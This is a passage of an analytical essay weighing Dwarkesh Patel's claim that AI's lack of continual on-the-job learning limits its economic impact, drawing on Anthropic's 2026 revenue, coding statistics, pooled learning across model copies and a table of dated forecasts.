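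The saving depends on how many people need the skill. If a skill costs $C$ to teach and the model uses it $n$ times, training adds $C/n$ to the cost of each use. Suppose teaching a model to build financial spreadsheets costs $10 million. If the model uses that skill a billion times, training adds one cent to each use. Teaching a model to recognize macrophages on one laboratory's slides might cost only $5,000 in staff time, but if the laboratory changes its method after 500 slides, training adds $10 to the cost of each slide.

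The objection therefore works well for skills that many customers share and poorly for local ones. It would work better for local skills if a model could prepare its own training from a few comments. In 2025, Patel thought this sounded "really hard".

### Longer context and different ways of learning

Amodei doesn't think a model needs to update its weights to do most jobs. He describes in-context learning as a somewhat weaker and shorter-term version of human on-the-job learning, and points out that a million words would take him days or weeks to read. He regards longer context windows as an engineering problem. He thinks in-context learning and ordinary training could together bring in trillions of dollars in revenue and perhaps produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center".

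The evidence for this is stronger for facts and procedures than for judgement. Models can use a written rule, but in CL-bench they did worst when they had to discover a pattern in data themselves, and a longer context window alone wouldn't fix that.

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Steven Byrnes argues that training a model to imitate people is unlikely to teach it to keep learning as they do, because most of a person's learning leaves no written record to imitate. A commenter replied that a model could write itself notes, for example about where to look first the next time it encounters a certain bug, but Byrnes doesn't think notes are enough.

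In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert rejects the comparison between AI and people. He writes that AI developers have stopped trying to build a bird and are now trying to turn the Wright brothers' airplane into a Boeing 737. He thinks language models reason, though not as humans do, and expects them to learn continually in their own way. He also doubts that replacing human workers is the right goal, since AI could make them more productive instead.

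The airplane comparison is a good answer to the claim that a system must learn by changing its weights, as a brain changes its synapses, but it doesn't answer Patel's complaint about results. Airplanes fly without flapping their wings, but a video editor who makes the same mistake in June as in January is a problem however the editor works. Lambert's case depends on his prediction that larger systems with better memory will stop making such mistakes. When he wrote the essay in 2025, he expected this to start to "appear magical" within 18 months.

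The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the conclusion instead. Transformer quotes him as writing that language models stuck near their current level, without continual learning, would still have "a transformational impact". Someone could accept everything Patel says about learning and still agree with Mowshowitz, depending on how large a change they count as transformational.

### Weaknesses that may matter sooner

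One reader replied to Patel's June 2025 essay that for most useful tasks, something other than the lack of on-the-job learning holds AI back. In software engineering at the time, agents working alone couldn't match what a person does in three hours. They usually failed because they got confused or managed the work badly, which more experience at one company wouldn't have fixed. The reader also thought ordinary fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning could probably handle Patel's podcast tasks, but nobody had made it easy to use.

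Later evidence supports part of this. In the APEX-Accounting test, models had the company's records, and most of their failures came from poor reasoning. Amodei says unreliable computer use is one obstacle to deployment, although scores on the OSWorld test rose from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, told Patel in September 2026 that people are amazed by each new model but find it dumb after a month or so. Its weakest abilities, such as judgement and checking its own work, then limit what it can do.

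These weaknesses aren't entirely separate from learning, though. An agent that can't tell whether its work is good can't learn from it unless someone else checks it, so better judgement could improve on-the-job learning as well as ordinary performance. And even if other weaknesses matter more today, Patel's limit may still apply once models reason well and use computers reliably, because they could still lack local knowledge.

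### Anthropic's revenue

In December 2025, Patel proposed using revenue to measure how well AI can do knowledge work. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he argued that companies would spend trillions on AI that could do the same work. He estimated that AI companies' revenue was about four orders of magnitude short of that.

The gap has narrowed quickly since then. Anthropic published new figures in November 2026 as it prepared to go public. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter, up from $11.56 billion in the second. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives $16.29 billion for the first half, which implies $4.73 billion for the first quarter, more than the $4.59 billion for all of 2025. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, that is about 6,500 times Anthropic's 2025 revenue but only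 about 440 times its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion.

Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which normally means that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much. They must find the models useful even without humanlike learning on the job. Patel conceded in June 2026 that AI companies' revenue shows "enormous value" in training models for common tasks. The previous December, he had expected revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030, alongside significant progress on continual learning, but the revenue seems to be arriving before that progress.

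But revenue can't show how much more customers would pay for a model that learned their business. It is also a poor measure of how much human work AI replaces. A customer may spend more because agents use more tokens on each task, or because employees use AI for work that nobody did before.

The recent slowdown in Anthropic's growth is just as hard to interpret. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter to the second and by 47% from the second to the third, and that the company returned to an operating loss. Growth might have slowed because the tasks that need no local knowledge are running out, as we would expect if Patel is right. Other possible causes are competition, a shortage of computing power, and the difficulty of repeating such growth from a larger base.

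Patel and Amodei disagree about whether companies adopt AI slowly for reasons unrelated to its abilities. Patel calls this explanation "cope". He borrows an argument from Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants can enter the economy immediately if new kinds of labor take so long to absorb. He argues that an AI worker should be even easier to bring in, since it could read a company's messages and files in minutes. Amodei answers that adoption is fast but not infinitely fast, because managers still have to justify the cost and introduce a product to perhaps 3,000 developers. The comparison with immigrants is also imperfect because companies already have contracts, user accounts and rules of responsibility for new employees, while many still have to work these out for software that acts on its own.

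### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. If AI can do most of the work of improving AI, it may not matter much that it can't learn an accountant's job.

The 90% figure measures code, however, and writing code is only part of research. Suppose it takes up a share $f$ of a project's time and AI makes that part $s$ times faster. The whole project then speeds up by

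$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If $f$ is 30%, writing code ten times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 1.37, and writing it instantly by 1.43. People still have to choose the experiments, wait for the results and interpret them. In February, Amodei estimated the total speedup from coding models at 15 to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. Schulman likewise says that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make the person 100 times more productive.

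The figure also can't show whether research requires on-the-job learning. Researchers might supply the missing knowledge every time they give Claude a task, and a count of who wrote the code wouldn't include that help. Programming also has more of its job knowledge written down than any other field, so the same share in law or sales would be much stronger evidence against Patel.

Some people who expect rapid progress think that automated researchers will solve the learning problem. Patel finds this implausible, because such a researcher would have to discover how to learn efficiently while lacking a learning ability that children have. He adds that companies wouldn't bother to teach models consultants' PowerPoint skills if they expected to automate AI research soon. This second argument is weak, since PowerPoint skills bring in revenue that can pay for the research. It is harder to say whether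 a poor learner could discover a better learning algorithm, though its speed of learning may matter less if it can run thousands of experiments.

### Copies that pool what they learn

Patel believes that solving on-the-job learning would have enormous effects. A person who learns a job can pass on only part of that knowledge, while copies of a model could combine everything they learn. One system would in effect be learning every job in the economy, and he wrote in 2025 that it might quickly become a superintelligence even without further algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge suggested that specialized agents could work in different jobs while the developer periodically trained a central model on what they had learned.

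The computing already available makes this more plausible. The reader who said that other weaknesses matter sooner also estimated that a human brain performs about $3\times10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime, and that training runs would soon use $10^{27}$. A system that learned as much as a brain from each operation could fit more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning into one such run. If efficient learning needs far more computing than the brain uses, a run would fit far fewer lifetimes.

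Pooling experience across copies of an AI system would be most useful for rare events. Suppose a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 100,000. A doctor who prescribes it to 1,000 patients has about a 1% chance of seeing a case. A thousand copies with 1,000 patients each would together see about ten cases, and every copy could then recognize the next one.

Patel himself expects diminishing returns from adding more copies of an AI to ordinary work. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. He suggests performance could follow a power law in the number of copies. If errors fell in proportion to $n^{-0.3}$, an exponent chosen only for illustration, each tenfold increase in copies would cut errors by about half. Halving errors would then take 900 more copies starting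 from 100, but 9 million more starting from a million.

Patel's case for the bottleneck also weakens his case for pooling. If the most valuable knowledge is specific to one company, it won't help much at another. The wholesaler's rate of $18 a pallet is useless to a hospital, and the wholesaler's reason for correcting November sales promptly is confidential. The knowledge copies could usefully share is more general, such as how to find out whom to ask about a missing delivery, and models already learn many such skills in training.

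Cursor's Composer is an early example of pooled learning, since it trains on the experience of many programmers at once. Its modest gains show that pooling alone doesn't produce a rapid takeoff, but they are weak evidence about a system that learns as efficiently as a person.

Patel does not expect continual learning to give one company a permanent lead. He predicts that a first, partial version will reveal roughly how it works, and that competitors will soon copy and improve it, as they have copied earlier advances.

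### Forecasts and their record

The table lists forecasts made since March 2025. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's official forecast and explains why its author is skeptical. *When Memories Get Good* predicts modest but useful progress from saved notes alone, as models get better at ignoring irrelevant notes.

| Forecaster | What should happen | When | Late November 2026 |
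|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Nearly due |
| Patel, June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent manager could in a week | 50% by 2028 | Not due |
| Patel, June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily, organically, seamlessly and quickly as a person | 50% by 2032 | Not due |
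| Patel, December 2025 | An AI company releases a partial version that it calls continual learning | Probably 2026 | Partly right |
| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | 5 to 10 more years | Not due |
| Sholto Douglas of Anthropic | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | 2026 | Right only by a loose definition |
| Amodei, February 2026 | A single model learns on the job | "Good chance" within one or two years | Not due |
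| Amodei, February 2026 | Patel has no preference between a human editor and an AI after six months' work with each | About 50% within one to three years | Not due |
| *When Memories Get Good* | Saved notes make "prosaic" continual learning quite useful | 2026 and 2027 | On track |

Two other researchers are harder to place in the table. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the missing ability is a major obstacle. Andrej Karpathy, another early member of OpenAI, said the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from solving it. No one can show that this prediction is overdue, because it has no date and people can disagree about which papers count.

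A reader who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario estimated a 50% chance that AI would meet Patel's standard of humanlike learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's own date. He expected AI to automate programming first and then speed up the research that solves continual learning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also argues for an earlier date, on the grounds that recent methods for updating a model's weights may be closer to working than most people assume.

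Douglas's forecast has about a month left to come true. The best evidence for it is that leading models now improve with practice in some tests and that companies have begun to sell continual learning as a product. Inc. Russia describes Trajectory, an 18-person company whose platform collects feedback from a customer's applications and automatically retrains an open model on it. Harvey and Rogo use the platform to teach models about contract analysis and company valuation. The retraining changes the models' weights in response to real work, but Inc. Russia gives no measurements of how quickly the models learn or how much they forget.

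Bing Liu's standard is much stricter, because the system would have to gather its own training data and work out what problem to solve. No system has demonstrated this, so Douglas will almost certainly be wrong by that standard. Patel's prediction of a partial version in 2026 fits Trajectory's product, although he was writing about the large AI companies.

The deadline for Anthropic's forecast of Nobel-level ability is a few months away, and Amodei said in February that no AI had reached that level yet. Even if the forecast came true, it would be little evidence about on-the-job learning, because a model could outperform Nobel Prize winners at chemistry and still lack information such as who approves write-offs at a wholesaler.

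Andrew Lampinen, who led the experiments comparing fine-tuning with learning in context, gives the broadest definition of continual learning. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, he defines it as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* observes that researchers now largely treat the problem as one of managing context. A product that keeps good notes could solve that version of the problem without any change to its weights.

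Amodei and Patel could both claim that events had proved them right, because Amodei's forecast about a video editor covers one job and Patel's condition covers all white-collar work. Suppose that in 2028 an AI video editor keeps notes on Patel's taste. He asks for ten changes to its first episode but only two to an episode six months later, about the same as with a human editor. Amodei's forecast about the editor would have come true, and anyone who had predicted useful learning from notes could also claim success. But if AI accountants and lawyers still learned much more slowly than people, Patel could say that his condition remained unmet.
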